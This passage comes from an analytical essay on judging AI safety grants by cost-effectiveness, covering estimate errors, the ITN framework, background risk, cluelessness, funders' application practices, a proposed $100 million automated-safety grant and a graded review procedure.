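If a funder's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.12 orders of magnitude and the errors in them have a standard deviation of 1, the true values have a standard deviation of √(1.12² − 1²) ≈ 0.5. The funder can use the disagreement between two people's estimates of the same project to set a lower limit on the size of the errors, which may be larger because the two people may share some mistakes.

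The right adjustment also depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, simulated charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 50. The top charity looked only about 25% better than it was. With AI safety projects, the errors may well be larger than the real differences, which would require a severe correction. But a reviewer should first check whether the applicant has already made that correction. Someone who chose a 1% chance of success because most research fails has already used a prior, and shrinking the result again would count the same doubt twice.

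### Whether the formula measures the right thing

An estimate with honest inputs and a sensible adjustment can still measure the wrong thing, most often the average effect of funding instead of the marginal effect. If five microdooms per million dollars is the lie-detection team's average so far, and the elasticity is 0.1, the next million buys only half a microdoom, which is below Zhang's bar.

Other mistakes come from the ITN framework, which many funders use to compare whole problems. In this framework, the value of the next dollar spent on a problem is the product of importance (how much good comes from making progress on the problem), tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring) and neglectedness (the percentage by which the next dollar increases existing spending).

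*ITN 201* shows how an estimator can inflate the result by redefining the problem. Suppose the original problem is to vaccinate 100 people. The estimator adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, where almost nobody can reach them. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and just as neglected. A rule of thumb says that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100, so the estimator lowers tractability by a factor of 100. The project now looks ten times as good, but the money will still vaccinate the same 100 people, so tractability has actually fallen by a factor of 1,000, more than the rule of thumb allows for.

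Something similar happens by accident when a proposal to "prepare for advanced AI" counts the fair division of resources in space among its benefits, though nobody has a plan for making progress on that. There may also be a limit to how much even a well-defined approach can achieve. *ITN 201* doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to nearly zero, so an estimate that assumes it could will be too high.

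An estimator can also measure importance broadly and neglectedness narrowly. Suppose AI safety nonprofits receive $1 billion a year, and companies and governments spend another $3 billion (an invented figure) on the same danger. The next million dollars increases nonprofit spending by 0.1% but total spending by only 0.025%, so an estimator who counts the whole danger but only the nonprofit spending gets a result four times too high. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* warns that an estimator can also count one fact three times. If few people work on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness, on importance because the problem remains serious, and on tractability because nobody has tried the promising approaches.

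*ITN 201* still considers the framework useful for quick comparisons of narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes. For anything broader, it recommends making a second estimate by a very different route. For AI safety, one could ask what it would take to double technical work on the most severe risks. Someone in a forum discussion guessed that this would take about 400 more people, who might produce 50% to 100% as much value in a year as the existing field. A funder can then ask how much it would have paid for what the field achieved last year. If the answer is very different from the original estimate, at least one of them is wrong.

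The philosopher David Thorstad has a different complaint, about the value that estimators give to a reduction in risk. One of his examples is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which $250 billion reduces the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its value. They assumed that humanity would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life in all. If the biological risk is 0.5% per century, the cost is

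> $250 billion / (0.5% × 1% × 10¹⁶) = $0.50 per year of life

Thorstad objects that people who escape a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe later. He calls this *background risk*. If the total risk is r per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, not 10,000. He also objects that the calculation deals with the *cumulative* risk over the whole million years, when the project would realistically lower the risk only in the present century. With 10¹² years of life in each century, the corrected gain is

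> 10¹² × 0.5% × 1% / r

The effect on the cost of a year of life is large:

| Total risk per century | If the 1% cut lasts for ever | If it lasts one century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.50 | $50 |
| 20% | $200 | $1,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is $50 to $200. So the project looks far better than global health in the original calculation, but worse if the risk stays at 20% in every century. Many people who work on existential risk believe the risk this century is close to 20%.

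The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay high. Suppose it is 10% per century for three centuries and then drops to zero. The total risk is 27.1%. A project that lowers this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points lowers the total by 0.0081 points, so most of the benefit remains. Some people expect AI to bring about such a drop, if it doesn't cause extinction first. Thorstad can answer that this is a large assumption, but the drop doesn't have to be certain. One commenter argued that if there is only a 10% chance that the risk falls to zero after the present period, and it otherwise stays very high, reducing extinction risk is about ten times less cost-effective than if the drop were certain.

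His objection affects how much a microdoom is worth but not how many a project averts, provided that the period covered by the estimate is specified. It matters a lot to someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets for the sake of future generations, but much less to a donor who cares only about people alive today, for whom Zhang's bar works out to $125 per life. It doesn't affect the ranking of the lie-detection test and the training programme, since both would save the same future.

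### When nobody knows the sign

On a logarithmic scale, shrinking can turn 100x into 2.5x but can never make it negative. For a project that might speed up AI, the sign is often the main thing in doubt. In the earlier example, an elicitation project lowered existential risk by 1.2 basis points if the spillover share was small and raised it by 2 if the share was large. Suppose the funder can say only that the chance of a small share is somewhere between 30% and 70%. The expected reduction is then between

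> 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.04 basis points

and

> 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.24 basis points

Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for situations like this, where there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. On this view, someone who settled on 50% would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. Coverage Critic similarly argues that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake, and that the Bayesian remedies for the optimizer's curse are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly.

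The standard reply is that the funder has to decide anyway. Approving the grant makes sense only if the chance of a small spillover share is above 2 / 3.2 = 62.5%, so a funder who approves it is acting as though the chance were that high. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a strong version of this position, in which someone adjusts a probability as much as they think necessary and then acts on the result. It rejects that approach for treating a well-supported 50% and a shaky 50% alike, when people should be more hesitant to act on the shaky one.

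Both sides have a point, but the reply proves less than it seems to, because a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. Half the time, a funder who tossed a coin would also act "as though" the chance were above 62.5%, and nobody would learn anything about spillover from that. The threshold is still useful. The funder can ask whether any evidence justifies a probability above 62.5% and, if none does, pay for a test of spillover before paying for the project. Hesitation also makes sense when the probability is shaky, because a little investigation is more likely to change it, so waiting for more evidence is worth more.

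Cluelessness is a poor reason to reject only the projects one dislikes, because refusing a grant also has unknown consequences, and so does funding a malaria charity, if one counts its effects on the distant future. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Amodei suggested the more moderate position that maximising expected value can be the right goal even if writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to pursue it, much as physics applies to everything but is rarely the best way to study an economy. When a guess determines whether a project's estimated effect is positive or negative, a funder might reasonably trust a rule such as "don't publish methods that help capabilities" more than a calculated +0.1.

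### Comparisons in which the unknowns cancel

Many of these problems become smaller when two projects depend on the same unknown quantities. If both estimates contain the same guess about whether AI developers adopt safety tools, an error in that guess raises or lowers both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. With four inputs in each estimate, all uncertain by a factor of 3, the lead that one project needs for a 75% chance of being better is

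| Inputs that the two estimates share | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 times |
| One | 15 times |
| Two | 9 times |
| Three | 4.7 times |

An input cancels only if it multiplies the whole of both estimates. The harm from each lost month of preparation, h, is the same for every project, but it doesn't cancel because it multiplies only the amount subtracted for acceleration. In the earlier comparison, the estimate was seven microdooms for the training programme and six for the lie-detection test. If h is half as large, the amount subtracted falls from four microdooms to two for the test but only from one to a half for the programme, so the test now has the higher estimate, 8 microdooms to 7.5.

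The safest comparisons are therefore between projects that would do the same thing. Suppose two teams propose the same lie-detection test. One has a 30% chance of success and asks for $2 million, and the other has a 20% chance and asks for $1 million. The second team's chance of success per dollar is a third higher, whether the risk from AI is 1% or 50%, as long as the test has some value.

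## Deciding what to ask of applicants

A funder has to decide which grants warrant an estimate and who should make it. Most funders use estimates sparingly. In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for work on existential risk, guessed that its managers made explicit calculations for 5–20% of grants. One grantmaker had made them for classes of grants, such as websites or independent researchers, and then judged individual applications by rules of thumb. Another compared each application with a typical grant that barely qualified for funding. If the application cost 2.5 times as much, this grantmaker asked whether two grants like it would do more good than five of the marginal ones.

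Staff of the FTX Future Fund, which closed when FTX collapsed in 2022, made back-of-the-envelope estimates mostly when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund a whole area.

Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) have published four sample back-of-the-envelope estimates, which they call "one piece of a broader picture". The samples cover the tuberculosis drug, lead paint, fundraising and chicken welfare. None of them is about existential risk, and one forum commenter said they had never seen such an estimate that justified an actual existential-risk grant.

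Open Philanthropy's staff make these estimates themselves, to find out what would have to be true for a grant to meet their bar. For a $350,000 project on a handheld test for lead in paint, they estimated a return of about 6,500 times the cost, against a bar of about 2,000. Replacing any one input with its most pessimistic value still left the project above the bar. But if half as many countries adopt the test and its developers deserve half as much of the credit, the return falls to about 1,600, which is below the bar.

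### What recent calls ask for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, first asked for an expression of interest that should take no more than an hour. Applicants who passed that stage were expected to spend two to six hours on a full proposal. The published criteria include a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, a good track record, sound judgement and an awareness of what could go wrong. They also include cost-effectiveness, but only in the sense of a reasonable budget for the planned work. No criterion requires a numerical estimate of risk reduction.

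Applicants to the same funder's 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, started by submitting a 300-word statement. For a small grant, a short video call and some further information would usually be enough after that. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant. A 2026 biosecurity call from Coefficient Giving also began with a statement of at most 500 words.

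Other funders ask for different kinds of evidence. In *Automating research and forecasting*, Foresight Institute asks applicants to show clearly how their work reduces existential risk from AI. Its *Coordination and accountability* lists concrete products, such as a framework for deciding when to hand control to an AI, with a working demonstration. Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Research Grants 2025* that it regularly rejects proposals that cost too much for their expected impact, which implies that it compares the two. Schmidt Sciences, in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, separates grants of up to $1 million from larger ones.

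Funders do use numbers internally. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how one investigator scores an application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. A negative score lets a manager record that a project would do harm, for example by speeding up AI, but high scores from the other managers can outweigh it. Four scores of +5 and one of −5 average 3, so with a threshold of 2.5 the fund would approve a project that one manager gave the lowest possible score.

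According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS trainees working with a mentor from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team interview outside experts and write analyses of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the funder might start. So quantitative thinking is fairly common among funders, but requiring it from applicants would be a much bigger change.

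### The case for requiring numbers

Suppose the lie-detection team writes that its test "will help AI companies avoid releasing deceptive models". Most reviewers would accept this sentence. If the funder instead asks how likely a leading company is to delay a release because of a bad result, the team has to notice that its plan depends on such a delay, which it may never have asked a company about.

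A good written account of the strategy goes some way towards bringing out the same premise without false precision, so there is good reason to ask for it first. But without numbers, two reviewers can agree that companies "may well" delay a release when one means 60% and the other means 2%. Their estimates of the project's value then differ by a factor of 30, and they may approve it without discovering that they disagree.

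Numbers also help a funder compare very different projects. One grantmaker who quantifies nearly everything finds this especially useful for comparing, say, work to improve the US government's handling of AI with work to produce more technical research. But they think most people are right not to do the same, because most people's back-of-the-envelope estimates are often much worse than their intuitions. The method works for a small team whose members share assumptions and can settle disagreements, but it would be much less reliable if a hundred applicants each chose their own assumptions.

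The argument from large grants is more convincing. At Linch Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point, a $50 million project has to lower existential risk by half a basis point. If nobody can describe a plausible way for it to do so, that is a serious problem, and reviewers can easily miss it when the team is impressive or the proposal is well written.

Rejecting weak projects may matter less than finding excellent ones. In an example from the grantmaker who quantifies nearly everything, moving $1 million from a project that just meets the bar to one ten times as good adds $9 million of value, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the bar saves only $500,000. This is a good reason not to spend hours on small grants near the bar, but stopping a $100 million grant to an equally weak project saves $50 million.

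Published estimates would also help outsiders. Someone who asked the FTX Future Fund for its BOTECs pointed out that critics otherwise have to reconstruct the funder's reasoning, and may attack an argument the funder never made. A staff member replied that the fund mainly wanted to hear about grants that had caused problems people could notice without a fancy calculation. Such reports are useful, but they would not reveal a grant that had achieved nothing.

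### The case against

Funders who rank applicants by the applicants' own estimates reward optimism. If an estimate is the product of four guesses, a team that raises each guess by half makes its estimate about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), and each guess may still look reasonable. A more careful team with the same project then loses the grant.

Applicants benefit from sounding optimistic in prose too, so removing the numbers doesn't solve this problem. A better remedy is to ask for forecasts that someone can check within the grant period, which isn't possible with a forecast of microdooms. For example, the lie-detection team could forecast how many false answers its test will catch. After a few dozen grants, the funder can see whether the results that applicants called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

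Applicants also don't know how the funder thinks about risk. If a team puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the funder puts it at 20%, their estimates of how much a project reduces risk can differ by a factor of ten even if they agree about everything it would do. The funder should supply such numbers itself, including the harm from a lost month of preparation, so that applicants need to estimate only what they know best, such as the chance that their method works. Staff at the FTX Future Fund kept standard figures in mind for the size of each kind of risk and had considered publishing some of them.

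An applicant's estimate can also influence a reviewer who would otherwise have chosen a much lower one. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their own estimate before reading the applicant's. The ARM Fund has a similar problem internally, since its managers read the investigator's assessment before they score the application.

The requirement might deter some good applicants. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* argues that funders already expect every applicant to be good at both strategy and carrying out a project, although few people are. Requiring an estimate of existential risk would add another rare skill. The estimates would also take time. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 90 applications a month in early 2023, and five hours of modelling for each would have taken 450 hours a month, or nearly three people working full time. Most of that work would have been wasted on proposals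 that the fund could reject after reading a paragraph.

If funders do the modelling instead, it takes up the time of people who are even harder to replace. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* notes that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly take months. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by an expert, because it can't evaluate more. When Coefficient Giving was hiring in 2026, it expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, which is more than $15,000 an hour over 2,000 working hours.

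That is a strong argument against having staff make estimates for small grants, but not against estimates in general. A funder can pay an outsider to spend a few hours making one, and some funders already rely on temporary help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, takes on people for a month or two to recommend grants.

### Why one grantmaker didn't share the estimates

A grantmaker who had made many structured BOTECs for another funder decided not to include them in the feedback to applicants. One of the main inputs was the applicants' competence to carry out the project, and showing someone a very low score would have been awkward. The results were also roughly lognormal, so almost everyone would have looked bad once the grantmaker put the results on a common scale.

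The second problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose the scores of 100 applications have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The best score is typically about 320 times the median. If the best is 100, the median is 0.3 and only about seven applications score above 10. An applicant who scored 0.3 would probably feel insulted, even though they did better than half the others.

A logarithmic scale or a simple rank would avoid this. One person suggested leaving out the competence score, or publishing estimates only for successful applicants. Either would reduce the awkwardness, but competence can easily change an estimate by a factor of ten, and applicants are poorly placed to judge their own. This is another reason for someone else to produce the final figure.

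### A $100 million test case

The 2026 proposal *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows what is at stake. The author believes very powerful AI may arrive soon and that funders should find ways to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. Hiring people can't absorb that much money quickly, so the author wants funders to pay for AI labour instead. A team would get more money as it showed that its method scales:

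| Stage | Running the method ($ million) | Staff and other costs ($ million) | Condition for more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, for example one year | 3 | 2 | A graph showing that safety results improve with spending |
| Second grant | 10 | 4 | For example, four more points with little or no diminishing returns |
| Third grant | 100 | 8 | Continued good results, perhaps leading to $1 billion |

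The author suggests several uses for the money, including systems that monitor AI agents for bad behaviour and agents that search a model for hidden flaws. Apollo was building a monitoring product, so the author has both a stake in monitoring and relevant experience.

The best feature of the plan is that funding increases gradually, so a failed pilot costs $5 million instead of $127 million. But the funder should also count the failed pilots. If only one pilot in ten reaches the third grant, each success costs at least $50 million in pilots, plus $122 million for the later stages. At Zhang's bar, the successful project then has to lower existential risk by about 1.7 basis points to justify the whole programme.

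One commenter suggested a tougher check. Since $100 million is a large share of the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, doing very well on the safety measure should mean solving a similarly large share of the problem. This is a sensible way to notice that counting flaws in models is a long way from preventing a catastrophe, but as a funding rule it depends heavily on which total the funder chooses. Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety* put safety spending at roughly $100 million to $500 million a year. The grant would be 20% to 100% of that, but only 5.4% of the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026.

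The rule also assumes that all the money together would solve the whole problem. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 20%, and the year's $1.85 billion lowers it by one percentage point. Then

> 5.4% of the whole risk = 5.4% × 20 points ≈ 1.08 points = 108 basis points
>
> 5.4% of what the year's money achieves = 5.4% × 1 point = 5.4 basis points

A grant that lowers the risk by 10 basis points fails the commenter's check, even though it does nearly twice as much good per dollar as the average grant. The second calculation is fairer, but it still uses the field's average effect instead of its marginal effect.

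Another commenter thought that funders had enough money to make such grants without cutting anything else. Someone replied that the limit is staff time, so the programme would take attention away from other work. This is true, but large grants use little staff time per dollar. One person who spent six months on a $108 million grant would move money about seven times as fast as the minimum Coefficient Giving expects of a new grantmaker. This comparison doesn't show whether the money would do as much good.

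The commenter's main worry was that teams would game the measure. One suggested measure is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned "features" that a method finds inside a model. A feature is an internal pattern that represents a concept. The commenter wasn't sure what this measure meant, since a well-behaved model also needs to recognise terrible behaviour and so probably has features for it. A method could therefore find more and more of these features without finding any danger.

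To see how a graph can mislead a funder, suppose a pilot spends $3 million and reports 30 features, of which independent experts confirm 24. The second grant adds $10 million and brings the total to 130 reported features, but the experts confirm only 50. The reported number has risen in a perfectly straight line, at ten features per million dollars. The confirmed number has slowed from eight per million to

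> (50 − 24) / 10 = 2.6 per million

A funder who saw only the reported features would pay for the third stage. The experts don't have to check everything, because a random sample chosen after the work is finished would show the same problem.

The author accepts that gaming is possible, but replies that if every measure fails this way, the funder has learned something useful and should stop. This works only if someone notices that the measures have failed. The proposal requires both the funder and the team to be convinced that the measure is sound, but the team wants more money and the funder may want its programme to succeed. Someone with no stake in the next payment should therefore choose the sample and judge it.

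Acceleration is a bigger danger in the author's most ambitious example, automating conceptual alignment research. The author admits that progress might transfer to capabilities research, but thinks the attempt is worthwhile because AI companies plan to automate alignment research anyway. The author says teams should be careful about publishing and be willing to stop if the work speeds up capabilities more than alignment. That threshold is too lenient if the break-even spillover share is well below one, as in the earlier example. The author also wants funded teams to publish the relevant details "under all circumstances", which conflicts with being careful about publishing. A funder would have to resolve this conflict before the pilot starts.

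### Ten ways to judge a grant

The review of funding thresholds that SoGive commissioned compares ten strategies. The example in each row applies the strategy to the lie-detection test or the training programme:

| Strategy | Example | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Fund the test in half of many identical worlds | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Repeat this with every combination of contributors, to divide the credit | Even less possible | No |
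| Natural experiments | Compare trainees who barely got in with applicants who barely missed | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of existential risk | Multiply the steps from the test to a safer world | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative comparisons | Ask several people how many times better the test is than the programme | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Count the false answers that the test catches | Yes | Yes |
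| Sanity checks and thresholds | Ask whether the test could plausibly meet a minimum bar | Yes | Yes |
| Other funders' standards | Compare the test with what another fund supports | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Ask an experienced grantmaker | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Give points for strategy and track record | Yes | No |

The review is right to prefer intermediate outputs and thresholds, because a funder can use both without asking applicants to estimate existential risk. Its objection to rubrics is that a project with twice the points isn't necessarily twice as good. That problem matters less if the funder uses the points only to decide which applications to examine more closely.

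Natural experiments are more useful than the review implies. A single fellowship round is too small, but the review suggests combining several. MATS has several large cohorts a year, so comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place could show how much the programme changes careers. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal to the Long-Term Future Fund's donors, instead suggests searching online for respected junior researchers to see whether the fund supported them. That could show that the fund picked good people, but it wouldn't show that they needed its money.

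The review also calculates three thresholds. If the existential-risk community spent all its money and brought the risk down to zero, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, so funders should support any project that does better with enthusiasm. At the other extreme, the review imagines an effort by 10 to 100 million people, paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years, that takes the risk from 100% to zero. With the geometric midpoint of each range, the cost is

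> 32 million people × $63,000 × 16 years ≈ $32 trillion
>
> $32 trillion / 10,000 basis points ≈ $3.2 billion per basis point

The review rounds this to $3 billion and advises against funding anything more expensive. Technical safety research by talented PhD students falls in between, with a median of $26.7 million per basis point. A funder who can't find a lower cost per basis point should fund the students instead, as long as there are enough of them.

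Here is what a $100 million grant would have to achieve by each standard:

| Standard | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Same share of the whole AI risk, if that is 20% | 108 |
| Review's threshold for enthusiastic support | 19 |
| Same share of what the year's money achieves, if that is one percentage point | 5.4 |
| Review's median for technical safety research | 3.7 |
| Zhang's bar | 1 |
| Review's ceiling | 0.03 |

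A project expected to achieve 0.01 basis points fails every standard in the table, and one expected to achieve 200 passes them all. Between 1 and 4 basis points, whether a project passes depends on whether the funder could spend another $100 million on good researchers. The review's ranges are also very wide. For technical research, averaging its estimates of cost per basis point gives $94 billion, but averaging its estimates of basis points per million dollars gives 0.136, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The median is safer for a quick comparison.

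### A graded procedure

The following procedure combines these practices and arguments, but it is not any funder's policy. It separates five items because different people are best placed to produce them.

- **A causal story.** The applicant explains in a paragraph how the work would prevent a catastrophe, naming who would have to do something differently. For the lie-detection test, this is a company that delays or retrains a model after a bad result.
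- **A measurable intermediate result.** The applicant proposes a result that someone can check during the grant and says how likely it is. The funder agrees to the measure in advance. The lie-detection team might forecast a 60% chance of catching at least half of the known false answers in a model it hasn't seen, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest ones.
- **An argument about sign.** The applicant explains why the project would reduce risk even after its effect on AI progress, and what finding would make the team stop. Someone outside the project replies.
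- **A range.** The funder's staff, or an outsider they pay, combine the applicant's forecast with the funder's own figures for the risk from AI and the value of time.
- **An independent estimate.** Someone with no stake in the grant makes a separate estimate before seeing the first one.

A rough calculation shows when a range is worth the trouble. Suppose it takes a staff member five hours, has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and saves half the grant's value when it does. It then saves 5% of the grant on average. Suppose also that the $15,000 of grants that the staff member would have moved in each hour wait a year and lose 20% of their value. All these inputs except the $15,000 are invented. Then

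> cost = 5 × $15,000 × 20% = $15,000
>
> break-even grant = $15,000 / 5% = $300,000

An outsider who charges $100 an hour would cost $500, which lowers the break-even grant to $10,000. But someone also has to find and brief the outsider, so $300,000 is a reasonable starting point for most funders.

| Grant | Little risk of acceleration | Serious risk of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Under $300,000 | Causal story and, if the work allows, an intermediate result | Also an argument about sign, with a reply from one outside reader |
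| $300,000 to $5 million | Causal story, intermediate result and a range | Also an argument about sign, a test for spillover and an agreement about publication |
| Over $5 million | All of these except the argument about sign, plus an independent estimate | All five items, with several outside experts giving ranges for both benefit and harm |

Even applicants for the smallest risky grants must argue that their project would lower existential risk rather than raise it, because a useful discovery can spread far beyond the team that made it. An $80,000 project to improve how models reason could affect AI progress more than a $2 million training programme. For the largest grants, a funder could build on Ajeya Cotra's survey of experts, but ask the experts to estimate the size of each project's effect as well as vote.

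The $2 million lie-detection test belongs in the middle row, probably on the left. The $5 million pilot for automated safety research belongs there too, but the funder has promised in advance to consider a much larger grant, so it should commission the independent estimate while the pilot is running, especially as the later stages might be only a few months apart. A funder should also add up grants to the same project, so that a team can't avoid the stricter requirements by splitting $5 million into 20 applications.

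If the two estimates for a large grant differ by more than a factor of ten, the estimators should first check whether they disagree about a fact that one phone call could settle, such as whether any AI company has agreed to run the test.
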